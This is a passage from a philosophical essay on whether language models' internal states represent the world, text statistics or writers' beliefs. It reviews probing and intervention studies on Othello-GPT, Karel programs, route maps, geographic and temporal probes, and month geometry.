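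I think this is the best mathematical argument that model states are about the world, but it falls short in two ways. First, it supports the existence of a hidden fact with two values but doesn't show that the fact is rain. The argument would apply equally well if an editor tossed a coin each morning to decide which word reporters should favour. With more varied text, the coin would have to be replaced by something that behaves like weather in every way that affects the text, but simplicity alone would still not show that it is the weather.

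Second, the simplest description doesn't always involve ordinary hidden facts. Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025), in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, trained networks on a process that no finite-state hidden Markov model can generate. A predictor can still predict it with a few numbers, updated by rules borrowed from quantum theory. The networks' vectors closely matched this description, and matched an approximation built from ordinary hidden states much less well. The paper notes that such numbers need not be probabilities of hidden facts, though they always determine the probabilities of future text.

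The text description therefore fits every predictive state, while the hidden-fact description fits only some. This modestly favours the text view, because it gives one account of all the cases. But a defender of the world view can reply that weather is an ordinary hidden fact, and that the lack of such a fact in an artificial process is little evidence about states that form where there is one.

A bias toward simplicity within the network could even work against tracking the world. Dalla Riva considers a predictor that incurs a penalty β for each unit of information its encoding stores. If light and heavy rain are equally common, distinguishing them on rainy days adds 0.693β to the penalty and reduces prediction loss by 0.0037 nats, so it is worthwhile only if β is below about 0.005. As β rises, the predictor first loses the distinctions that help prediction least per unit of information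 stored, however important they may be to people. Real training doesn't explicitly impose this penalty, and whether gradient descent has a similar bias is a further question.

Unlike the mathematics, a history-based theory can include the fact that the training reports came from reporters who looked at the weather and usually got it right, not from coin flips or from people who had the words' meanings reversed. But the theory still needs a principle for tracing the explanation past the text to its source.

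## What do models trained on games and programs show?

When a model is trained on ordinary writing, it is hard to tell whether training kept a state because it matched the text or the facts behind the text, since nobody has a complete record of those facts. With a board game or a simple programming language, a short program can work out every fact behind the text. Researchers can therefore train a small model on the text alone, look for those facts in its internal activity, and check each one against the program's output.

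### Othello from lists of moves

Two people play Othello on an 8 × 8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs flip to the player's colour, so one move can change many squares, and a disc may flip several times in a game.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of up to 60 tokens, each naming the square where a disc went, such as "C5". The training data didn't include disc colours, flips, the board or the rules.

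In new games, the trained model's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained copy. To check whether the model had memorized games, the researchers trained another copy without any games that open with C5, which make up a quarter of the possible games. Its error rate on the excluded games was 0.02%.

They then trained probes to read from the model's activity whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes, which take weighted sums of the activity, were wrong on at least 20% of squares, not much better than the roughly 27% for an untrained network. Probes that were small neural networks were wrong on only 1.7% of squares at the best layer, compared with about 25% for an untrained network.

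A probe can also find information that a model doesn't use. Li and colleagues therefore edited the model's activity until the probe classified one disc as the opposite colour, then compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The edits reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12, counting both illegal moves included and legal moves left out. In a second set of 1,000 cases, with positions that could not arise in any legal game, the edits still reduced the average from 2.59 errors to 0.06.

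### Mine, yours and empty

Linear probes failed because they were trained to classify discs as black or white. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) instead trained them to classify discs as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). Accuracy rose from 75% to 99.6%. Editing also became simpler, because adding one fixed vector for "mine" or "yours" to the activity at each layer was enough to flip a disc. The edit left an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without it.

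This code suits the later layers' task of predicting legal moves, because legality depends on which discs belong to the player whose turn it is. Disc colour matters only for determining that. Something similar may happen in Sudoku, where a digit's legality depends on its row, column and box. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026), a study of a transformer trained on Sudoku, reports a representation organized by these groups instead of by single cells. A theory that explains a state's content by what its consumer needs would predict this.

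A high probe score can still be misleading, because much of the board is easy to work out from the moves. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, calculated how well a method could do if it used who placed each disc but ignored every flip. It got about 80% of squares right, more than the linear black-and-white probe. The "mine or yours" probe closed more than 90% of the gap between this method and a perfect score, so the network's activity contains information about the effects of flips.

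Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven different language models on Othello and concluded that all of them learned the layout of the board and that the features they learned were very similar.

But Othello-GPT doesn't predict moves from its representation of the board alone. From about the middle of the game, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the correct board. With few empty squares left, the network may be able to use shortcuts, such as checking whether an empty square has "mine" discs all around it. Editing the represented board still worked in these late positions, reducing the errors from 1.99 to 0.11, so the network seems to use both the board and shortcuts.

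### Changing the rules

Studying a single trained network tells us little about why training kept a state, so it helps to change what training rewards and see whether the state changes too. Brodjian, Hobley and Perona did this in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators* (2026) by training identical networks on games with different rules. They scored edits from −1, if the predictions still fitted the original board, to +1, if they fitted the edited one.

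Under the standard rules, three methods of editing all scored above +0.8. In one variant, discs never flipped. Every game then filled the same checkerboard pattern in a different order, so a disc's colour depended only on its square, and the network did not need to represent colour separately from position. A probe could read the colours perfectly, even from an untrained network, but changing what the probe read had almost no effect, and these edits scored −0.93 or worse.

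Comparing the two versions of the game gives some of the clearest evidence in these experiments about what training selects. In the variant without flips, the correlation with colour was perfect, but using it would not have improved the network's predictions. Under the standard rules, colour affected which moves were legal in a way that position alone could not predict, and the network did use colour.

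In another variant, again with no flips, players could place a disc next to any disc of their own colour. Most edits failed, even though legal moves still depended on colour. One method succeeded when the researchers fitted it to a single point in the game, which suggests that the network encoded the information in a form that changed from move to move. Brodjian and colleagues suggest that complicated rules leave fewer shortcuts that predict moves as well as the board does.

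They also trained networks to predict views of two discs moving in a flat world, where each view was a single row of pixels. Probes could read the positions of the discs, but edits based on the probes failed. In a version with eight pixels, the researchers changed the viewpoint unpredictably at every step, so one state had to serve many possible views. The score of one editing method rose from +0.21 to +0.55, and that of another rose from −0.07 to +0.42. The gain disappeared when the part of the network that produced the view had access to the whole history. Transformers trained on text normally have this access, so varied text may do less to make them form a single reusable state than it first seems.

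Othello networks also represent squares that make no difference to the next move. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) gives two reasons. A network can compute something now because it will help predict later moves, and it uses the same weights at every move, so a calculation that is useful at one point also runs at others. On this account, training can keep a state because it helps predict moves elsewhere in the game, even if it doesn't help predict the next one.

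### Programs, and what a probe can learn by itself

A probe is also trained, so it might work out the facts from a record of the text even if the model hasn't. Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, designed a control for this. Their programs were written in Karel, a teaching language in which a robot moves around a grid, and used five instructions: move forward, turn left, turn right, put down a marker and pick one up.

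Each of the 500,000 training texts contained five pairs of grids, showing the world before and after a program ran, followed by the program. The texts never showed the grids in between. After training, the model wrote a correct program for 92.4% of new sets of grids. As the model wrote, researchers used probes to try to read the robot's position, its direction and whether an obstacle was in front of it at that point in the program. During the second half of training, the probes' accuracy and the share of correct programs rose closely together.

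To find out how much of this was the probe's own work, Jin and Rinard changed what the instructions meant. For example, they swapped "turn left" and "turn right", calculated where the robot would then have gone, and trained new probes to read those positions from the same model activity. If the activity were only a list of instructions, a probe should learn to follow the new meanings as easily as the real ones. The results for the robot's current state were:

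| Probe | Real meanings | Left and right swapped | All five meanings changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| One-layer network | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Two-layer network | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

Accuracy fell in every case, so the activity fits the real meanings better than the invented ones. But the drop is small for the strongest probe, which could apparently work out much of the answer itself. The drop may also understate what the model contains, because swapping left and right usually makes the robot follow a mirror image of its real path, which a probe could calculate from the real path. Jin and Rinard did not edit the robot's position in the model's activity, so their results don't show that the model uses that position to choose instructions.

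The control also assumes one way of reading the grids. If we read every row from right to left and swap the meanings of the symbols for east-facing and west-facing robots, "turn right" means a left turn and every training text is still correct. As with the weather reporters whose words were reversed, the text doesn't determine which of two worlds it describes.

### Good predictions from incoherent maps

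A model can predict almost perfectly without tracking the facts. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 rows high, until the board is full. A program that picks a column at random will choose a legal move over 99% of the time, because columns are rarely full.

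They therefore tested whether models treat two texts alike when both lead to the same situation, and differently when they lead to different ones. Their main example used directions between points in Manhattan, based on taxi records. They trained models on shortest routes, on shortest routes with simulated traffic, or on random routes. Nearly all the turns the models predicted were legal, and a linear probe could identify the current intersection from their internal states at least 91% of the time.

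When two routes led to the same intersection and had the same destination, the models should have allowed the same continuations after both. The model trained on shortest routes did so only 10% of the time, and the one trained on random routes only 50%. A map the researchers drew from the random-route model's routes contained streets that ran in impossible directions and crossed over other streets. Replacing one turn in a hundred with a random legal turn reduced the share of valid journeys from 99% to 69% for the model trained on shortest routes. The random-route model handled these detours much better, presumably because its training included many roundabout journeys.

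The same tests partly support the Othello findings. The original Othello-GPT, trained on random games, scored 98% on treating two openings that lead to the same board alike. A version trained on championship games scored 0%. The order of an expert's moves may reveal something about how that expert plays, and a good predictor should use it, so the low score isn't entirely a fault. But the championship model also made illegal moves after detours, which a difference in playing style can't explain.

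Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, looked instead at what models learn easily when trained on a new task. They trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits, and it predicted positions with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. They then trained it further on a small number of examples of the gravitational force on a planet. Its force predictions were poor and implied a different law for each sample of solar systems. In one of these laws, the force depended on the cosine of a cosine of one body's mass and not on distance.

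The orbit result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the training text contained little information about part of what the model had to learn. The force on a planet is proportional to the planet's mass, but a light planet's path hardly depends on its mass. This doesn't explain why the laws were also wrong about distance. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) distinguishes geometric fits, which can predict what happens next, from the physical mechanisms that explain it, and an orbit predictor may need only the fits.

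The 2025 study also found that Othello models generalized to new tasks as if boards with the same legal next moves were the same board. When the researchers trained a model to output the whole board, it often got some discs wrong but still produced a board with the right legal moves. This may seem to conflict with the success of board edits, but the two tests may depend on different layers. Brodjian and colleagues found the board in the middle of their network and the calculation of legal moves in the later layers, and a new task may draw mostly on the later layers.

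### Criteria for a world model

Some of the disagreement is about what counts as a world model. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) proposes criteria based on a network's internal activity. There must be a simple mapping, such as a linear probe, from the activity to some aspect of the world. The model is "learned" if no equally simple mapping recovers the same facts from the input, and "emergent" if none recovers them from the output. It is "causal" if the network's representation of those facts helps determine the output, which researchers can test by changing that representation.

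The "learned" condition matters especially for ordinary language, because simple co-occurrence statistics (how often words appear near one another) already contain a rough map of some facts, including geographical ones. It also separates the two Othello cases:

| Training text | Simple mapping | More than the input gives | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Othello, standard rules | yes, 99.6% of squares | yes, since ignoring flips gives about 80% | yes |
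| Othello without flips, standard placement | yes, 100% | no, an untrained network also gives 100% | no |
| Karel programs | partly, 63% with a linear probe | probably, given the changed-meanings control | not tested |
| Manhattan routes | yes, 91% to 99% of intersections | probably, since an untrained network gives 10% | not tested |

The first, third and fourth cases also seem to be emergent, because different boards can have the same legal moves, and the same instruction or turn can occur with the robot or taxi in many positions. The orbit study doesn't fit in the table because it tested what the model learned next, not what its activity contained.

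Good behaviour is neither necessary nor sufficient for meeting these criteria. A program could play noughts and crosses perfectly from a table of every possible game without modelling the board. A network can also have a world model and still rely on brittle shortcuts, which is how Li, Viégas and Wattenberg interpret Othello-GPT. Similarly, the route models could contain a usable record of the current intersection that other parts of the network do not use. Intervening on that record would help to settle this.

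The criteria also leave the question of content open, because the same activity may map just as simply to a property of the text.

### The board and the moves

*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) points out that in Othello, the rules and a list of moves together determine exactly one board. "The disc on this square is mine" and "the moves so far leave a disc of mine on this square" are therefore true in exactly the same legal games, so Othello-GPT's state cannot be wrong about only one of them. The weather reports, by contrast, could differ from the weather, because six reporters out of ten could write "wet" on a dry day.

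Rain leads to a sentence about rain, but the board after move 20 results from the moves the model has read. Earlier boards limited which moves were possible, but the current board did not cause any of them. Neither the current board nor the next token caused the model's state, so Neander's theory has the same difficulty with both.

The edits to impossible boards again fit both descriptions of a predictive state, as being about the board and as being about the moves. No sequence of legal moves leads to such a board, yet the network still predicts the moves that would be legal on it. This may seem to favour the board, because it would be odd to call the network's state a summary of moves that nobody could have made. But an impossible board has legal next moves too, so someone who favours the text view can say that the state is about which moves may come next.

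A better test would use records that can be wrong. Suppose a scorer at a real Othello match writes C4 when the player chose C5. The players continue from the real board, so a later move in the record may be illegal on the board that the record implies. A model trained on many such records could predict better by inferring the scorer's mistake. If its state then matched the real board instead of the recorded one, this would be evidence that it tracked the game itself, not just the text. Such a state could be wrong about the board even when it summarized the record correctly.

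In poker, the text and the facts differ to some extent, because players' cards influence their bets but the bets do not reveal exactly which cards they hold. *Emergent World Beliefs* (2025) therefore looks for probabilities of different hands in a transformer trained on records of poker games. Even if a model assigned those probabilities as well as the record allows, it could still favour the wrong hand.

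Ordinary text is an imperfect record of the world, since writers make mistakes, leave things out, lie, joke and invent. The Othello experiments give good reason to think that training on text can produce states that track facts not stated in the text, and that a network can use those states to predict. But random Othello games have no writers with mistaken beliefs, so they cannot show whether a state would track the facts, the writer's opinion or the usual wording when these disagree.

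## What do models trained on ordinary language show?

We have good independent measurements of some subjects that people write about. Atlases give the positions of cities, biographical databases give the years people died, and vision scientists have measured how similar two colours look. Researchers have compared these measurements with the internal activity of models trained on ordinary writing.

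### Colours, places and dates

Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, used data from an earlier study in which 51 speakers of American English each named 330 colour samples. For each of the 18 most common colour words, the researchers averaged the coordinates of the samples given that name, in a colour space where distance corresponds to how different two colours look. They also took vectors for the same words from BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, three language models that had learned by filling in missing words or spotting replaced ones.

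Words for similar colours tended to have similar vectors, but the correlation was modest. The researchers measured it with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. For colour words in simple sentences such as "the skirt is red", BERT's best layer scored 0.24, which means that roughly 62% of the comparisons came out the same way for the vectors as for the colours. When the researchers shuffled the colours, no significant correlation remained.

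Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, ran the names of 39,585 places through Llama-2 base models with 7 to 70 billion weights. They trained linear probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude from the activations at the last token of its name. They did the same for the years in which 37,539 historical figures died. On names the probes had not been trained on, those for the largest model reached an R² of 0.91 for places and 0.84 for years of death. The R² was only 0.36 for places within New York City, many of which are obscure.

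A probe could score well even if the model contained no map. If the model only marked which country each place is in, the probe could learn from its training examples where France is and put every French place in the middle of it. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore trained probes with one whole country left out. For each place in that country, they measured the share of other places that the probe put closer to the correct spot than it put the place itself. For the largest model, this share was 16%, compared with 7% when the probe's training included the country and 50% for random guesses. The probes usually put the missing country in roughly the right direction but at the wrong distance. Gurnee and Tegmark took this as weak evidence for a map, since the model might also mark larger regions, which would help a probe place a country it had never seen.

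More recently, Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026) extended this kind of decoding to commercial models in *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*. They used only the vectors that companies such as OpenAI and Google return for a piece of text. They subtracted the vectors for a few late texts from those for a few early ones, then ranked other texts along the resulting direction. They report that this recovers meaningful structure in both time and place from texts such as US presidents' State of the Union addresses.

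### The same maps in word counts

Places and dates affect which words people use together. Texts about two French towns mention the same language, institutions and neighbouring places, and biographies of people from the same century share that century's events and vocabulary. A model that tracked only co-occurrence statistics might therefore give neighbouring places similar vectors, and a probe could predict their locations from that similarity.

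Researchers can test this explanation with static word vectors. Algorithms such as GloVe and fastText give each word one fixed vector, based on the words that occur near it in a large body of text. No network then processes the name or sentence containing the word. If a probe does as well on static vectors as on a language model's activity, its success with the language model is not evidence of anything beyond co-occurrence.

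Static word vectors do almost as well as BERT on colours. In Abdou and colleagues' tests, the static vectors scored 0.23 on Kendall's tau and BERT scored 0.24. The researchers also fitted linear maps from vectors to colours, and measured how much more of the variation these maps explained than maps fitted to shuffled colours. The static vectors scored 0.72 and BERT 0.76. Colour words that often occur in fixed phrases, such as "Red Army" and "Black Death", matched the visible colours less well, as we would expect if word use shapes the vectors.

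Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, made the same comparison for Gurnee and Tegmark's places and historical figures. These are the results for names that also have a static vector for their Wikipedia article:

| Vectors | Latitude and longitude (R²) | Median error | Year of death (R²) | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged over the words in the name | 0.48 and 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
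| Static vector for the Wikipedia article | 0.79 and 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia-2.8B, a language model | 0.77 and 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
| Llama-2-7B, a language model | 0.89 and 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

The vectors for Wikipedia articles come from the words around links to each article and from the links between articles. Their R² is about the same as Pythia's on places and Llama-2's on dates. They have an unfair advantage because each vector already belongs to a particular place or person, whereas a language model has to infer which one a name refers to.

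Coarse information can also produce a high R². Someone who knew only which country each place was in, and always guessed that country's average position, would score at least 0.96. Someone who knew only each person's century would score almost 1. Barenholtz found that ordinary words can help with this kind of sorting even though they don't give a longitude. The names of eastern places had vectors closer to those of British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", while the names of western places had vectors closer to those of American universities such as Purdue.

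Llama-2 also does better than GloVe within countries, although its probe's latitudes correlated with the true ones at only 0.35 there, against 0.06 for GloVe. Barenholtz then removed from Llama-2's activity everything that a linear map could predict from the country, and trained a new probe on what remained. The correlation rose to 0.55, and it was still 0.46 after he also removed what the static vectors could predict. So Llama-2 has finer information about position than these static vectors supply. But static vectors are a weak form of word statistics, since "sharp" has the same vector in "a sharp pain" as in "a sharp suit", and richer statistics might supply the rest.

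None of the vectors passed a harder test, in which Barenholtz left a whole continent out of the probe's training and had the probe predict its coordinates. Over all the continents, every probe did worse than a single fixed guess would have. This is evidence against a map with straight, evenly spaced axes. But a curved map could also fail this test, because a straight line fitted to part of a curve becomes inaccurate beyond that part. The largest model Barenholtz tested was Llama-2-7B, and current models, which are much larger, may do better.

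### Why the months form a circle

In many language models, the vectors for the twelve months lie roughly on a circle, in calendar order. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derived this shape from word counts. They score the association between words i and j as

(P(i,j) − P(i)P(j)) / (½(P(i,j) + P(i)P(j))).

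P(i,j) is how often the two words occur near each other, and P(i)P(j) is how often they would do so by chance. The score is 1 if they occur together three times as often as chance, 0 if exactly as often, and −1 if a third as often. Algorithms for static word vectors in effect choose vectors whose dot products match these scores as closely as possible. (To find a dot product, multiply the matching numbers in two vectors and add up the results.)

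Take the four seasons, and suppose that each season's name scores 1 with itself, 0 with the seasons next to it and −1 with the opposite season. Two numbers per word are enough to match every score:

- winter: (1, 0)
- spring: (0, 1)
- summer: (−1, 0)
- autumn: (0, −1)

These four points lie on a circle in calendar order. The algorithm received only the scores, and the circle appears because each score depends only on how far apart two seasons are.

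Karkada and colleagues found that how often two months occur together in Wikipedia depends mainly on the interval between them. They proved that when this symmetry holds, the word vectors consist of sine and cosine waves, and that the slowest waves are the largest. For months, the slowest pair of waves traces a circle. Years do not repeat, so their vectors form an open curve. Places form a curved sheet from which a linear probe can recover approximate coordinates. The predicted shapes closely matched both static word vectors and the internal activity of language models.

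Word counts can therefore explain the geometry without any knowledge of calendars or maps. But Karkada and colleagues also asked what explains the word counts. When they deleted every co-occurrence of one month with another from the Wikipedia statistics, the month vectors still formed a circle in the right order. (They left out May, which is also a verb.) The order came from other seasonal words. For example, "ski" tends to appear with the winter months and "beach" with the summer ones. A few highly seasonal words were enough to recover the circle, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

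Their explanation is a hidden variable t, the time of year. Each seasonal word i has a time t(i) at which it is most common, and its probability at time t is

P(i | t) = P(i) × (1 + g(t − t(i))),

where g is highest at zero and falls away on either side. Averaged over the year, the association between two such words depends only on the difference between their times. Because so many words follow this pattern, deleting the 144 entries for pairs of months, out of 625 million for a vocabulary of 25,000 words, hardly changes the overall shape.

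Someone who thinks the states are about text can point out that the algorithm used only word co-occurrence counts, even though it didn't use those between months. Someone who thinks they are about the world can reply that the seasons caused those counts and that the algorithm recovered the seasons' order. Both descriptions are accurate, as they were for the weather reports. The co-occurrence explanation therefore shows that a map-like geometry can come from word statistics alone, but not that the geometry is unrelated to the world.

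Whether a model's state is about text or about the world affects what counts as an error when word counts are a poor guide to the facts. "Ski" appears with "December" more often than with "August", but Australians ski in August. A state that put the Australian ski season in December would match the word counts but be wrong about Australia.

### Does the model use what a probe can read?

In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Iwan Williams applies the two conditions behind Shea's notion of exploitable resemblance to language models. The first, causal sensitivity, requires later processing to respond to the internal pattern. In an example Williams borrows from Shea, slight differences in colour between a person's brain cells happen to match some pattern in the person's surroundings. Nothing in the brain responds to the colour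 of its cells, so the match does not affect what the brain does.

The second condition is success relevance, which means the match helps explain why the system succeeds at its task. Distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain might happen to match distances between asteroids. Even if the frog's brain uses those patterns, their match with the asteroids doesn't help explain how the frog catches flies. A match that meets both conditions is called an exploited correspondence.

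Interventions provide evidence that neurons tracking dates and places affect a model's predictions. Gurnee and Tegmark found a single neuron in Llama-2-7B whose activity tracked the release dates of songs, films and books. When they fixed its activity at different values, the model predicted different decades for the same work. They also set individual neurons to zero and looked for the words that became hardest to predict. For one neuron that tracked location, these included "Europe" after "one of the oldest cities in". For another, they were mostly codes and figures in descriptions of local climates.

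Williams discusses an experiment by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick on relations between vectors. They took the change a model makes when it goes from "Poland" to "Warsaw" and added it while the model was processing other countries. This often moved the model from "China" to "Beijing" or from "Somalia" to "Mogadishu", but had no effect in 37% of cases. The result suggests that the network uses the relation between a country's vector and its capital's.

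In *More than Correlation*, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-Neo, a model with 1.3 billion weights, the name of a city followed by "is located in the country of". Midway through the network, they changed the city's vector in small steps so that a probe would place the city closer to its true location, or further from it. The model's accuracy at naming the country rose by only 0.18 percentage points after 80 steps closer, but fell by about 50 points, to almost zero, after 80 steps further away.

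Chen and colleagues suggest that the gain was tiny because the model was already close to its best. The large drop is harder to interpret, because pushing a vector far from its usual position may damage more than the information about location. In a more specific edit, they moved Tokyo's vector towards the location of Buenos Aires and used a separate classifier to read the country from the last layer. The scores for Argentina and Brazil rose, while those for Japan, China and South Korea fell. General damage would not explain this pattern, although the changes were too small to alter the classifier's answer.

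A model can also contain a clear structure and make little use of it. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) studied structures that models learn from a prompt. In one set-up, they put unrelated words such as "city" and "wing" on the squares of a hidden grid, then wrote out a long random walk in which each word was next to the previous one on the grid. As the walk went on, the models' vectors for the words came to form the same grid.

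The four models, which had between 4 and 27 billion weights, reliably gave a neighbouring word when they continued the walk directly. They did poorly when the walk was in a user's message and they had to give the next word in their reply, a few tokens later. Yet their vectors matched the grid about equally well in both cases.

In a second task, the prompt also included examples of a rule, such as moving two squares down, and the model had to apply the rule to a new word. Accuracy reached only about 40% on a grid of 16 squares. When the prompt gave each word's coordinates instead, some models got more than 75% right, so the rule was not the main difficulty. Commercial models that write out their reasoning had only limited success with similar tasks.

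Lepori and colleagues call a representation "inert" in a given context if it plays no causal role in the model's response, even if a probe can read it. The grid was largely inert when the model had to apply it to something new. In Othello without flips, a probe could likewise read the disc colours, but the model did not use them. A network may produce an inert representation as a side effect of another calculation, or for use elsewhere in the text.

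The grid raises a further problem on a history-based theory. It existed only in one prompt, so training could not have selected a state for tracking it. Any function the arrangement has must come from a general mechanism that training selected, such as one that gives similar vectors to words that keep occurring together. Training could have kept such a mechanism because it helps predict the next word, which the models also did well when they continued the walk directly.

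### Counting characters

Some states meet both of Williams's conditions and are plainly about text. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) examines how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text with a fixed line width. This task is harder for a model than for a person because the model receives tokens and cannot see the line's length.

Suppose no line in a document is longer than 35 characters, and the current line reads "The capital of Australia is", which takes up 27. Adding a space and "Sydney" would bring it to 34, which fits, but a space and "Canberra" would bring it to 36, so "Canberra" has to go on a new line. To predict whether a line break comes next, the model needs to estimate how much room is left and which city the writer is about to name.

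Gurnee and colleagues found that the model adds up token lengths and represents the running count as a position along a curve in its activity. Attention heads, the parts of the network that move information between tokens, then transform this curve to estimate how far the text is from the edge. Later processing arranges this estimate and the length of the next word so that a simple boundary separates the cases that need a line break from those that don't. The researchers confirmed this account with interventions and also found character sequences that disrupt the counting, which they compare to visual illusions.

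If the model's count is 33 when the line has 27 characters, its state is wrong about the line, and nothing outside the text bears on the error. A correct count helps explain why the model predicts line breaks well, and so why training kept the mechanism. We would want the same kind of evidence to show that a state is about cities or seasons.

The line-break example also suggests that one model can have some states about text and others about the world. Its estimate of the room left on the line is about the text, while its prediction of "Canberra" might depend on a state about Australia. We therefore have to ask what each state is about, because there may be no single answer for the whole model.

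### Sydney or Canberra?

Changing a model's output by editing its map does not show that the map is of the world, because moving Tokyo's vector towards Buenos Aires also moves it towards the words people use about South America. Williams raises two objections to treating Chen and colleagues' results as evidence that the model exploits a correspondence between its vectors and real places. First, Chen and colleagues scored the answers against the true countries, whereas training had rewarded probable words. Second, they changed only how well the vectors matched real locations, and did not compare this with changing how well the vectors matched word statistics.

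Williams proposes a test that would make this comparison:

1. Find cases in which word frequency and fact differ. The name "Australia" may occur with "Sydney" more often than with "Canberra", and "Nigeria" with "Lagos" more often than with Abuja, the actual capital.
2. Choose a layer at which the relations between the vectors for countries and cities affect the output. Adjust these relations to match the actual capitals more closely, then separately adjust them to match the co-occurrence statistics more closely.
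3. Measure performance by the standard that training set. For a base model, this is the probability it gives to the words that actually come next, across a wide range of passages. For a model that developers have fine-tuned to give true answers, it is how often the answers are true.
4. See which adjustment improves performance more. Researchers can also weaken each match in turn and see which change does more harm.

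If the model relies on the real capitals, a closer match to them should help more at some layer, even when the score depends only on predicting text.

However, the effect of an edit depends heavily on the layer. If 70% of writers put "Canberra", an edit to the last layer that raised the model's probability from 70% to 99% would more than double the average loss, even if the model had used the correct capital to reach its prediction. After an edit to an earlier layer, the later layers could still adjust for a writer who is bad at geography.

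None of the experiments on colour, place or time described here makes Williams's comparison between facts and word statistics. Chen and colleagues come closest, but they tested only one side of it. Gurnee and Tegmark scored some of their neuron experiments by the loss on real text, which is the right standard for a base model, but they did not make the comparison either. Barenholtz also calls for tests in which the facts and the words conflict, for example with places whose names and neighbours suggest the wrong location.

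Chen and colleagues' tiny gain suggests that if a trained model is already close to its best, improving either match may hardly change its performance. Most of the evidence would then have to come from weakening the matches. It would be difficult to make the two weakening edits equally large and equally damaging to the rest of the model's activity, as the comparison would require.

The outcome would also depend on which word statistics the researchers chose. "Sydney" may be the city that occurs most often near "Australia", but "Canberra" is probably the one that most often follows "The capital of Australia is". If the model's states matched the actual capitals better than the names that occur most often near each country, that would be good evidence that the model doesn't rely only on which names occur near each other. But someone who favours the text view could say that it relies on which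 name usually follows the whole phrase, which agrees with the facts. To rule this out, the test would need questions that most writers answer wrongly, so that even the most common direct answer is false. That answer would also be what most writers believe, so if the states matched the word statistics better, the model might be tracking either the words or the writers' beliefs.

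## Are the states about the writers?

Rain affects a text only through a writer who believes it is raining and decides to mention it. If an honest writer is wrong about the weather, the text reflects their mistaken belief. A model can therefore predict text better by estimating who is writing, what they believe and what they want, and its states might be about those things.

### One false sentence, several possible writers

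We can write the probability of a text as a sum over the ways the world could be and the people who could have written it:

P(text) = Σ_w P(w) Σ_a P(a | w) P(text | a).

Here w is a state of the world, and a is a writer with particular beliefs and aims. The world affects which writers are likely. For example, rain makes most people believe it is raining. But w does not appear in the last term, because once we know what a writer believes and wants, also knowing the weather doesn't help us predict what they will write.

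Suppose half of all days are rainy, and everyone who writes about a day puts either "It rained all day" or "It was dry all day". On a dry day, the writers might be:

| Writer | Share of writers | Chance of "It rained all day" | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows it was dry and reports it | 80% | 0 | 0 |
| Mistook a sprinkler for rain | 10% | 1 | 0.10 |
| Knows it was dry but wants an excuse for missing a run | 5% | 1 | 0.05 |
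| Novelist setting a scene | 5% | 0.5 | 0.025 |

So 17.5% of writers write the false sentence on a dry day, and they will probably continue in different ways. The mistaken writer may be puzzled by the dry pavement, while the one making an excuse will avoid mentioning it. The novelist can make the pavement wet or dry to suit the plot.

Knowing the weather helps a reader tell these writers apart, though it adds nothing once the writer is known. Suppose the shares are the same on rainy days, except that the 80% report rain and the mistaken 10% think it was dry. Then 87.5% of writers write "It rained all day" on a rainy day. A reader who sees only that sentence should put the probability of an honest mistake at 9.5%, but one who also has a weather station's record of a dry day should put it at 57%.

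On a history-based theory, writers are strong candidates for what the states are about. Training rewarded matching writers' mistakes, and Schulte's immediacy condition favours writers because they are a nearer cause than the things they describe.

### Authors and characters

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, argues that models sometimes infer roughly what the writer of a text believes, wants and intends. These inferences affect the model's predictions much as a person's intentions affect what they write. Andreas adds that we shouldn't expect a model trained on writers who disagree to have beliefs of its own, and that the beliefs belong only to the individual people it models in a given context.

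Andreas illustrates this with an imaginary encyclopedia. Some of its authors believe the propositions in set A, some believe those in set B, and some believe both sets, including the contradictions. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 articles without labelling the authors. Each article listed ten propositions that its author believed. At the fifth token of a new article, a linear probe identified the kind of author 98% of the time.

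This is about as well as any reader could do, if each token is a proposition and the two sets are equal in size and don't overlap. Among authors who believe everything, one in sixteen will take all five propositions from the same set by chance, so about 2% of all articles are misleading. The network also used this information. When Andreas started it in the average state for articles by A-type authors, it generated A-type propositions 89% of the time.

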